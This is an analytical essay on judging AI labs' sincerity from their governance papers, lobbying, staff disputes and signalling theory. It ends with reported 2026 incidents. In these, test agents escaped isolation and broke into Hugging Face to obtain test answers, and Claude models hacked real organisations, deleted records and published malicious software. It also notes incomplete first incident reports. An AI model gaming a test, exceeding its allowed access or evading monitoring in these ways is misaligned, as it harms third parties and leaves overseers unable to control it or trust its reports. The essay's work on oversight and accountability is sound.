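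Salvaggio also argues that OpenAI had helped defeat similar ideas in a California bill, though he acknowledges that it may have objected to the details or to state-level regulation. OpenAI offered research grants of up to $100,000 to develop its proposals. Its 2023 grants had the same maximum but funded work on unanswered questions, whereas Salvaggio describes the new ones as money to advance the company's own ideas. Such grants can fund criticism or support, depending on what the recipients are free to conclude.

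#### The blueprint of June 2026

OpenAI announced its next proposal in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), a web page under the heading "Global Affairs" that lists only "OpenAI" as the author. In the proposal itself, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI asks Congress to base a federal law on state laws from California, New York and Illinois. Large developers would have to assess severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, hire an independent auditor every year and report critical safety incidents. The federal law would preempt, or override, state laws on the same risks.

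The blueprint would also make CAISI the main federal institution for evaluating advanced AI. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not stop a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

By the criteria in the table, OpenAI's blueprint is lobbying in the ordinary sense. OpenAI names the law it wants and the agency that should administer it, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders in Washington the same week. Posting the blueprint online was not a lobbying contact under American law, but any request Altman made to those leaders about legislation could have been one.

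That label does not make the proposals bad. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research organisation, noted that most commentators had asked why OpenAI wrote the blueprint. It instead examined each provision and asked what would have to exist for the blueprint to work.

It found first that many of the duties rely on things that don't exist yet, including agreed methods for measuring dangerous capabilities and a supply of certified assessors. If Congress overrode state laws before these existed, working state rules could be replaced by a federal system that could not yet function. OpenAI's text partly addresses this by placing preemption after a comprehensive federal framework is "in place". But Congress can pass the parts of a proposal in any order, and it can enact preemption much faster than researchers can develop a new science of measurement.

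The institute also objects that the blueprint leaves important terms undefined, including "severe risk", on which the duty to evaluate models, the protection of whistleblowers and the rules on liability all depend. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report. An AI company that had to report "critical safety incidents" under an equally vague law could decide that most of its incidents did not qualify.

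Finally, the institute argues that the evaluation is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. If five labs submitted models in the same month and CAISI had staff to finish only three evaluations before the deadline, the other two labs could release their models anyway. OpenAI can fairly reply that without a deadline an underfunded agency could delay useful products for months, and its blueprint calls for more money, staff and computing. But a company that benefits from a missed deadline has less reason to press Congress for that money. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block a release, so at least one frontier lab was willing to propose something stricter than OpenAI's version.

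The AI commentator thezvi reviewed the blueprint more favourably in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, calling it a "highly reasonable document" that went well beyond expectations. Even so, thezvi warned that fines of a million dollars would not deter companies of this size, that the government might enforce the law selectively or not at all, and that Congress might never act again once it had overridden the states. These worries are much the same as the institute's, though thezvi might support the deal.

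The blueprint would also give OpenAI a smaller commercial advantage. OpenAI asks federal agencies to stop using frontier AI systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. This is a reasonable precaution, but it would also favour companies that already work with CAISI, including OpenAI, over foreign or open-source competitors that don't. A legislator could accept the rule and still ask how a newcomer would get an evaluation.

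### Where the test fails

The department behind a document doesn't reliably show whether it is research or lobbying. Shavit said at the start of his April 2024 talk that he had done all the work on the white paper while on OpenAI's policy research team. He described the team as a kind of think tank inside the company, concerned with society as a whole and not just with OpenAI. He had since changed teams, and the host introduced him as a member of global affairs, which might suggest that the paper came from the company's lobbyists.

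The same text began as research and later became material for advocacy. In the talk, Shavit recommended using the practices in law and insurance, but also admitted that all seven together would not prevent a catastrophe. An official in the audience would have heard both an honest account of the research and an argument for a policy, so it would be a mistake to classify the talk as only research or only advocacy.

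Lobbying can also be more accurate than research. If a company asking for a law misdescribes existing laws, its opponents will point out the error within days, whereas a mistake in an obscure academic paper may go unnoticed for years. And a lab that knows the marks of research can imitate several of them by adding a researcher's name, a section on limitations and a small grant programme.

The test's most serious weakness is that it applies only to public documents. Suppose a lab's economists complete ten sound studies of how agents affect employment, and five find gains while five find losses. If the lab publishes all five that found gains but only one that found losses, each published paper could pass every question on the list, but a reader would still think the evidence favoured gains by five to one. To judge the whole set, the reader has to know whether the lab's researchers can publish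 unwelcome results and disagree in public.

### Whether staff can publish and dissent

Miles Brundage, who co-authored the white paper and had earlier led OpenAI's policy research team, left the company in October 2024, six months after Shavit praised the team's independence. Brundage wrote in a public post that he wanted to work on industry-wide problems and be less biased. He also found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him, because OpenAI's prominence meant that many people reviewed its output from many angles. He thought a company could reasonably restrict publication, and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but said the restrictions had become too much for him. OpenAI replied that it fully supported his decision to continue his policy research outside industry and expected to learn from his work.

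Brundage's account is credible evidence of constraint because he was not hostile to OpenAI and conceded part of its case. It does not show that OpenAI suppressed any particular finding. Review by lawyers, publicists and security staff can delay or weaken a paper even if none of them wants to hide anything, and the effect on readers may be much the same as if they did.

A dispute over economic research in 2025 came closer to an allegation of suppression. Citing people familiar with the matter, WIRED reported that December that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on AI's negative economic effects, such as job losses. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September, had told colleagues in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company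 should not avoid hard subjects. He argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, it should also build solutions to the problems its researchers identify. A spokesperson defended the team's work as rigorous.

Kwon's argument has some force, since people who lose their jobs need more than a paper about it. But it leaves out cases where the company knows of a harm and has no solution yet, which is when publication would be most useful to a government. In OpenAI's favour, the team published substantial work in this period, including a large study of how people use ChatGPT that Cunningham co-wrote. However, usage statistics are less awkward for the company than estimates of job losses, so that study doesn't settle the dispute. A journalist could get further by asking a lab who can block a paper, on what grounds, and how many it has blocked or delayed in the past year.

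#### The firings of October 2026

A year later OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang had helped run OpenAI's programme of safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that OpenAI, in its first public statement, accused them of handling sensitive information outside its procedures.

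A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had exceeded their job mandates. Before joining OpenAI, they had started a paper, with contributors from across the industry, on preserving the ability to monitor models' written reasoning. Balesni was now trying to secure commitments between companies on the same problem. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, kept his managers informed and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported the work.

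*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said publicly that OpenAI had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, and had told him so only verbally. Wang said the reason in her case was her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting. She said she had asked for the access to be removed, but the IT department had not acted. According to the letter, when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

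OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its information policies. It did not connect the firings to METR or Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the researchers had shared or with whom.

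A letter that 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent to Altman on 29 October gives further details. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that OpenAI allegedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Disappearing messages could conceal a leak, but many people use them routinely for privacy, and the researchers deny giving confidential information to outsiders. The members of Congress asked what the three had shared and why it justified dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

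The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company investigating a security breach has good reasons to control information about it, and employment disputes often limit what an employer can disclose. The researchers have reputations to defend. But OpenAI could describe the kind of rule they broke without revealing secrets, and that would help its remaining staff as much as the public. The letter's most practical request is for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

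Koch (2026) is more critical in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. The three, who help whistleblowers in AI companies, point out that Altman endorsed "employee-like access" for independent evaluators on 12 September. They argue that within three weeks OpenAI had reportedly fired people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators. This is the sceptics' strongest point, although it assumes a reason for the dismissals that OpenAI disputes.

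The firings could affect future research even if OpenAI was justified. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious choice is to talk to fewer outsiders and propose fewer awkward papers. Readers would have no way to notice the missing work. But by the researchers' own account, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and people could disagree openly until the week of the firings.

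Disagreement inside a company also has to reach someone who will act on it. According to the House letter, which cites The New York Times, months before the Hugging Face breach two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

In its June blueprint, OpenAI itself had asked Congress to protect employees from retaliation when they tell company leaders, regulators or "other appropriate authorities" about credible concerns over severe risks. This protection probably would not have covered the three researchers. An outside evaluator such as METR may not count as an appropriate authority, and the researchers describe their conversations as ordinary work, not as reports of wrongdoing. The proposal also does not define "severe risk", as the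 Institute for Security and Technology had pointed out, so employees would have to guess whether a concern qualified before deciding whom to tell.

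## When a publication is evidence of sincerity

The researchers who left or lost their jobs at OpenAI may have believed everything they published there. That tells a legislator little about OpenAI, because the people who write a governance paper rarely decide whether the company will follow it. Authors are sincere if they believe what they write, but a company has no single set of beliefs, so its sincerity is better judged by how much it will give up for its stated aim. The aim in OpenAI's 2023 white paper is to keep agents safe and accountable, and the company might have to delay a launch or pay for more computing to monitor them.

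People in the same company can disagree about making that sacrifice. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a New Yorker account of an early presentation at OpenAI by Page Hedley, whom Dario Amodei had hired in 2017 as the company's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley outlined how OpenAI might avert an arms race, perhaps through a coalition of labs. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei later left and now runs Anthropic. Companies also change over time. NeuronFeed reported that Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified in May 2026 that the company had become "more like a product-focused organization".

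### What a regulator can learn from words alone

Economists call a statement cheap talk if lying is no harder for the sender than telling the truth and carries no penalty of its own. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender makes a statement, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. The statement is cheap talk, but the receiver can still learn something from it.

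Suppose the risk from a new agent is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and only the lab knows it. The regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the risk warrants, while the lab wants them 10 points looser. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred strictness. If the regulator took the lab's figure at face value, the lab would understate the risk by 10, and if the regulator added 10 to compensate, the lab would understate it by 20.

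The lab can credibly report only whether its risk is above or below 70. The regulator then sets strictness at 85 or 35, the middle of the reported range. A lab whose risk is exactly 70 would like rules at 60, halfway between 35 and 85, so it doesn't mind which report it gives. Labs with lower risks prefer 35 and labs with higher risks prefer 85, so all report truthfully. If the lab wanted rules set 25 or more points below its risk, the regulator could learn nothing from its statements.

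Cheap talk is more informative when the sender and receiver want similar things. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender whose interests match the receiver's can reveal everything it knows, but if one side's gain is always the other's loss, the receiver might as well ignore the message. Labs and regulators both want to stop criminals from hijacking agents, so a lab's advice on prompt injection deserves some credit even if the lab gave up nothing by offering it. Their interests overlap less on who should pay when an agent causes harm, so a regulator should be warier of a lab's views on liability.

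*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, which a sender can falsify without penalty, to verifiable information, which a sender can withhold but not falsify. Many statements fall between these ends. Anthropic's checkable claims about Claude Code are near the verifiable end.

### When a cost separates sincere labs from insincere ones

The theory of costly signals goes back to Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can see how much education an applicant has, but not how able they are. Georgiadis explains in *Module 16*, a set of lecture notes on the model, that the signal is credible because only able workers will be willing to study for longer. Education could work as a signal even if it taught nothing useful, as long as less able people found it harder.

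The signal works if its cost to a sincere lab (*c*ₛ) is less than the value of the public's trust (*B*) and its cost to an insincere lab (*c*ᵢ) is greater: *c*ₛ < *B* < *c*ᵢ.

Suppose trust is worth $100 million in government contracts, and a lab can earn it by opening its agents' logs to outside inspectors for a year. A lab that already monitors its agents would spend $40 million on staff and security to do this. A lab that never built the monitoring it described would spend $150 million, because it would have to build that monitoring in a hurry. The first lab would gain $60 million by opening its logs and the second would lose $50 million, so only the first opens them.

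A donation to safety research is weaker evidence of sincerity because it costs both labs the same. Both would donate $80 million, and neither would donate $120 million. The donation distinguishes them only if the sincere lab values the research for its own sake. If it values the research at $30 million, a $120 million donation has a net cost of $90 million, and it will donate when the other lab won't. The size of a donation is therefore a poor guide to sincerity unless the reader also knows how much an insincere company would have paid.

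### Updating a belief about a lab

Real acts rarely separate sincere companies from insincere ones this cleanly, so a reader has to work with probabilities. Suppose there are 100 sincere labs and 100 insincere ones, and that 90% of the sincere labs and 70% of the insincere ones would publish a governance paper. Of the 160 labs that publish, 90 are sincere, so a reader who sees a lab's paper should raise the estimated chance that the lab is sincere from 50% to about 56%.

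Now suppose that 60% of sincere labs and 10% of insincere ones would delay a profitable agent until outsiders had tested it. Of the 160 labs with papers, 54 sincere and 7 insincere ones would delay. If a lab with a paper also delays, the estimated probability that it is sincere therefore rises to 54 out of 61, or about 89%. Multiplying odds gives the same result. The odds start at 1 to 1, the paper multiplies them by 9/7, and the delay multiplies them by 6, which gives about 7.7 to 1.

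What a lab doesn't do is also evidence. If a lab publishes the paper but doesn't delay the agent's release, it belongs to a group of 36 sincere and 63 insincere labs, so the estimated chance that it is sincere falls to 36%, below the starting estimate.

These figures are invented, and different ones would give different answers. The calculation also goes wrong if the same evidence is counted twice. Ten papers, each with a ratio of 9/7, would appear to raise the estimate to over 92%, more than the paper and the delay do together. But a lab with a policy department that writes one paper will probably write nine more, whatever its motives, so the later papers add very little evidence.

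### Four ways to pay for a promise

*Decoding Intentions* (October 2023) applies this theory to AI. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote it mainly for policymakers who need to judge the intentions of governments and companies. It describes four mechanisms, which differ in when the sender of a signal gives something up and whether it can avoid doing so.

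Tying hands means making a public promise that will be damaging to break, such as a commitment to test AI models. A governance paper ties a lab's hands if it contains a promise precise enough for outsiders to notice a breach. OpenAI's white paper consists mostly of suggestions, which OpenAI could ignore without breaking its word. A lab can also weaken a promise later. In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Its new pledge holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

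The sender pays sunk costs at the start, whatever it does later. CSET's examples include large investments in facilities for testing AI. For a governance paper, the sunk costs are the authors' time and any grants issued with the paper. OpenAI's research grants are a sunk cost, but an insincere company of the same size could have afforded them just as easily.

Installment costs are future costs that the sender will bear, again whatever it does. CSET's examples include continuing verification of AI systems and accounting for the use of AI chips. A paper would impose an installment cost if it committed the lab to publishing every year how often its agents had exceeded their instructions. If the lab could stop publishing whenever the figures looked bad, though, it would only have tied its hands.

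Reducible costs are those a sender pays at the start but can partly recover later, depending on what it does. CSET's examples include investment in AI models that are easier to interpret. A paper fits this category if the lab also builds the system the paper proposes. If Google builds the policy engine in its 2025 paper, for instance, it can recover some of the expense by selling agents that businesses trust, but it would recover nothing if it left the engine unused.

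CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender will lose something if it backs down. This definition fits tying hands better than sunk or installment costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down. Patell and Guest (2026) explain why this matters in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that a fixed cost is poor evidence of restraint because an aggressive state would also accept it. The aggressive state may even be more willing to do so, since it gains the chance to dominate its rivals later.

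Patell and Guest write about states, but their reasoning could also apply to labs. An insincere lab that expects to profit from cutting corners once regulators relax values their trust more than a sincere lab does, so its willingness to make a large fixed payment to win that trust proves little. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as money held in escrow. Suppose a lab deposits $50 million and gets it back after two years if an auditor confirms that it ran the monitors it promised. A sincere lab loses only the use of the money for two years, while an insincere one loses the whole deposit. Patell and Guest concede that such arrangements are unfamiliar and that the deposit may be too small to outweigh the gains from breaking the promise.

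They also warn that intentions change, because decision-makers leave or come to want different things. A signal that separated sincere from insincere companies in 2023 may be poor evidence about the same companies three years later.

### ChatGPT, Claude and OpenAI's board

A case study in *Decoding Intentions* looks at how two labs released their language models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a system card, a detailed account of the model's risks and testing. Researchers liked the card, but Toner and her co-authors thought it was less effective as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Competitors had hurried to catch up with ChatGPT, and Google had created a "green lane" to speed up its product reviews. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a low-key research preview, so its release sent what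 CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* calls an unintentional signal.

Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. The brief treats the lost revenue as an installment cost and the delay as a credible sign of commitment to safety. That is reasonable, but outsiders can't easily measure the sacrifice because they don't know how well Claude would have sold or how ready it was. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts a similar choice in April 2026, when Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave the model only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic gave up sales, but the news that the model was too dangerous for general release also advertised its capabilities.

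Toner was a member of OpenAI's board when the brief came out. Altman wrote to colleagues that he had reprimanded her for it, and that the brief was dangerous to the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's use of data. Toner defended the brief as an academic paper. Altman then tried to remove her from the board, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, which summarises reporting by The New York Times. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* reports that a source told The New Yorker he had set directors against one another to remove her.

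In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. Staff threatened to leave en masse, he returned within days, and Toner resigned. The brief was not the only cause. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), Toner testified in 2026 that a "pattern of behavior", including problems with honesty and candour, had led to the dismissal, rather than any one action. Tasha McCauley, another former director, also said at the trial that Altman had misled the board. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* says he had lied to a fellow director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed.

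Toner's criticism is good evidence of her sincerity, because it put her seat at risk. It may have worried Altman for that reason, since he wrote that any criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight. His reaction is weaker evidence about OpenAI's commitment to safety, because a chief executive under federal investigation might object to public criticism from a director however much he cared about safety. But OpenAI's directors were there to hold the company to a charitable mission, and a director who can't discuss the company's failings in public is less able to do that.

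### Costs that fall harder on rivals

An act that costs a lab money can still be selfish if it costs competitors more. Suppose a law requires every lab to pay for an annual audit, which costs a large lab $20 million. A small rival can't afford the audit and leaves the market, and its former customers bring the large lab $60 million in profit. The large lab gains $40 million overall, even if it has no interest in safety.

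Economists call this raising rivals' costs. It makes the evidence in the Bayesian example much weaker. If 40% of insincere labs would perform the costly act, instead of 10%, the act raises the estimate only from 56% to 66%.

A company can use the same strategy without asking for a law by voluntarily exceeding the legal standard. The government may then conclude that compliance is cheap and impose the higher standard on everyone, including rivals for whom it is expensive. A company may also exceed the standard to prevent a law. 3BL Media's *When Does It Pay for Companies to Signal That They Are “Green?”* summarises research by Lyon and Maxwell, who argue that substantial self-regulation reduces the risk of regulation. But it also reveals that the company's costs are low, which can make it a target for strict enforcement if a law passes anyway. So a lab that spends heavily on safety may want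 a law, want to avoid one, or simply care about safety.

This objection came up in September 2026, when four leading American AI companies endorsed a possible pause in development. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and the investor Bill Gurley have repeatedly pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the frontier labs could freeze their lead in place. The objection is weaker against a lab that slows down alone, because that lab loses ground to its rivals. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI said that month it had paused training of its most advanced models. Such a pause would be better evidence of sincerity than an endorsement, if outsiders could check how long it lasted and how much work it delayed.

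### Mixed motives

Another investor, Gavin Baker, told his followers that Amodei was surely sincere in proposing new AI rules, and that the rules would also be good for Anthropic's business in the long run. These claims are compatible. Alexander argues for Amodei's sincerity in more detail. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligent AI in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so a stake in an AI company can't have caused his belief in the danger. Many researchers without such a stake share that belief. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

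This is strong evidence that the people giving the warnings believe them, but it doesn't establish what their companies will do when safety and profit conflict. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, also objects that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as the military use of AI. Even an honest warning could have that effect, and a company could find the distraction convenient.

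Readers therefore learn most from cases where the two motives conflict. In one case reported by Axios, Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. The refusal may have pleased Anthropic's staff and some customers, but Anthropic still lost a government customer.

### Cheap papers that become expensive

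A paper that was easy to publish can cause trouble for a company later if people hold the company to it. OpenAI's founding mission did so in Musk's lawsuit, which claimed that the company had abandoned its charitable purpose to enrich insiders. One day in May 2026, the jury heard three witnesses suggest that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Still, the mission statement had helped to put OpenAI through a long public trial. A white paper has less legal weight than a charity's purpose, but journalists, customers and employees can quote it too.

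Pressure on a lab after it publishes a paper may improve its behaviour even if the paper began as public relations. The pressure doesn't show that the lab meant what it wrote, unless the lab expected it when it published. A lab that expects such pressure has a reason to have its lawyers soften the wording, so "must" is slightly better evidence of sincerity than "could".

### Applying the theory to a new paper

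If a lab publishes a paper recommending that every agent have a monitor, a reader can first estimate how likely a lab with no interest in safety would have been to publish the same paper. If that is very likely, the paper should barely change the reader's opinion, and the reader should look for something such a lab would have avoided, most obviously paying for monitors on its own agents. This kind of evidence comes from a lab's products and the laws it supports.

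The reader then needs to know whether competitors would also bear the cost. If the lab runs monitors while its competitors don't, it bears the cost alone. If it only asks for a law that requires monitors everywhere, the reader has to work out whether the law would hurt smaller rivals more than the lab.

It also matters whether outsiders could tell if the lab stopped doing what it promised. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't generally make structured claims about safety that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. Outsiders could hardly ever tell if a lab broke a promise of "appropriate monitoring", whereas a promise to review every payment an agent makes, and to publish the share of harmful payments the monitor missed, gives an auditor something to check. This assessment is worth repeating after a change of leadership or the loss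 of a technical lead, since either can change what the lab is willing to give up.

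## Comparing the papers with the labs' own agents

A reader can check a lab's paper against its practice by taking one recommendation, finding a system it should cover, and looking for evidence that outsiders can confirm. Labs run agents in customer products, but also in training and in tests that outsiders rarely see. The choice of system matters a lot because the products have the best documentation, but the most serious known failures of 2026 happened in tests.

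### What companies disclose about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a good place to start for the products. It records 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents, such as who developed it, when it asks for approval and how a user can stop it. The researchers used public information and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents themselves. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but substantive comments arrived for only four of the 30 agents. The entries describe the agents as of the end of 2025, so they predate most of the models in the 2026 incidents. The index's website still presented this edition as the current one in June 2026.

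The AI Agent Index classes 13 of its 30 agents as having frontier levels of autonomy. According to its *Further Details*, only four of the 13 have published safety evaluations that cover the agent and not just the model inside it. These are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer discloses no internal safety results, and for 23 there is no information about third-party testing.

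Companies disclose less about safety than about other aspects of their agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 17% of all entries and for 56% of those on safety, evaluation and social impact. They describe a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which a company publishes a high-level safety framework but only some of the evidence needed to assess the risk. Evaluating the model alone is a poor substitute for evaluating the agent, because it leaves out the agent's tools, memory and permissions.

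The Index also gives a rough picture of how far the industry follows some of the practices in OpenAI's 2023 white paper.

| Practice | What the 30 agents' documentation shows |
|---|---|
| Isolation | 9 run in a sandbox or a similar closed environment |
| Legibility | 10 show users detailed records of actions along with the agent's reasoning |
| Attributability | 7 publish stable identifiers that websites can check; 6 imitate ordinary human browsing |
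| Interruptibility | 20 have a pause or stop control; 4 that act autonomously have none in their documentation |

The frontier labs do better than most of the companies that build on their models. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its web requests. A charitable reader can conclude that the companies writing governance papers also document their own products most thoroughly. They also have more safety staff to do this work than a typical software vendor.

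But the Index measures what a company publishes, which may differ from what it does. A developer could test thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a long account of weak tests. HubSpot, which sells agents for marketing and sales, had an outside firm try to break into its system but doesn't give the firm's methods or results, so a buyer learns almost nothing about whether the agent is safe.

A study of older promises has a similar limitation, because it scored companies on what they had disclosed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI came first with 83%, while the average was a little over half. The average was only 17% on the commitment to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Companies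 have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, so a low score doesn't prove that the weights are easy to steal. OpenAI's high overall score also doesn't show that it could contain its own agents, as events the following summer made clear.

### Four incidents and the practices they tested

Neither survey could show how labs treat agents during tests. Since July 2026 the labs' incident reports have supplied some of that evidence, although the labs chose what to include. The best-documented cases are these:

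| Incident in 2026 | Began | Found | Made public | Practices that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 8 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | Isolation, monitoring, stopping the run |
| Claude models break into three organisations | April, for the earliest | 24 July | 30 July | Isolation, monitoring |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into other parties' systems | January | August | 9 September | Isolation, monitoring |
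| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | 18 July | About two months later | 9 October | Limits on actions, default behaviour |

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. In its first public statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. The company had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, to find out what the models could do without them.

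According to a technical report OpenAI published later, staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the break-in. In late May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared software service, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to agents in the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the run. By 5 July responders had found that agents had taken administrative control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

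Agents reached the internet again the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI stopped the tests on 19 July, after another alert. That was 22 days after the first alert and three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in by an attacker it had not yet identified.

Isolation failed first, because the agents found flaws in the software that separated them from the internet. OpenAI's researchers had warned of this weakness in the 2023 white paper. In the failure on 27 June, the monitoring tool worked and people could have halted the agents, but they decided not to. The white paper's advice on interruptibility is mostly about whether a user can stop an agent, and much less about when someone should.

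OpenAI also had better monitors than the ones it used on this test. It had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but used them mainly on its internal coding agents and not on research. According to the technical report, the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The automatic reviewer in Codex, its coding product, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

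OpenAI presents the result for Codex as reassurance about its products. A sceptic can reply that customers had a safeguard that the company left out of one of its riskiest tests. The need to measure the models' full ability only partly explains the omission. A classifier that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking, but a monitor that only alerts staff would not have changed the agents' scores.

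The incident is also relevant to the white paper's first practice, checking that an agent suits its task. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages to one another. If testers had first removed the impossible tasks, the agents would probably have had much less reason to look for workarounds.

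OpenAI told the public a day after it connected its agents to the break-in, but its first account was incomplete. OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which is true of the alert on 19 July, but didn't mention the alert on 27 June. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted OpenAI's short update in late July with the victim's 23-page report. OpenAI's later technical report runs to 38 pages and includes the embarrassing decision not to stop the run, which a company interested only in its image would have been tempted to omit.

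#### Anthropic's break-ins during tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had found three incidents by the next day. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs. In each incident, a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's systems while looking for a piece of hidden data in an exercise. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed.

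The isolation failed for a simpler reason than at OpenAI. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left the internet connection open. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access but did not say which systems were off limits. Neither firm watched the tests closely enough to notice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

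The first search missed a fourth case because it did not include a set of records from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these records in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. They showed a break-in from January that nobody had noticed for about seven months. The company then extended the search to some 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

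Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well the models act as people intend). It said Claude had believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. Claude Mythos 5, for instance, had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When researchers reran parts of that episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

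The September report says "we should have avoided making such strong claims" about the models' beliefs. It also mentions that Claude Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July report does not. The July account was more flattering, and Anthropic used it to contrast its incidents with OpenAI's, which is a reason for scepticism. But Anthropic then published a correction, supported by experiments, that made its models look worse. Under the theory of costly signals, that is better evidence of sincerity than an accurate first report would have been, because a company that wanted only to look good could have left the July account alone.

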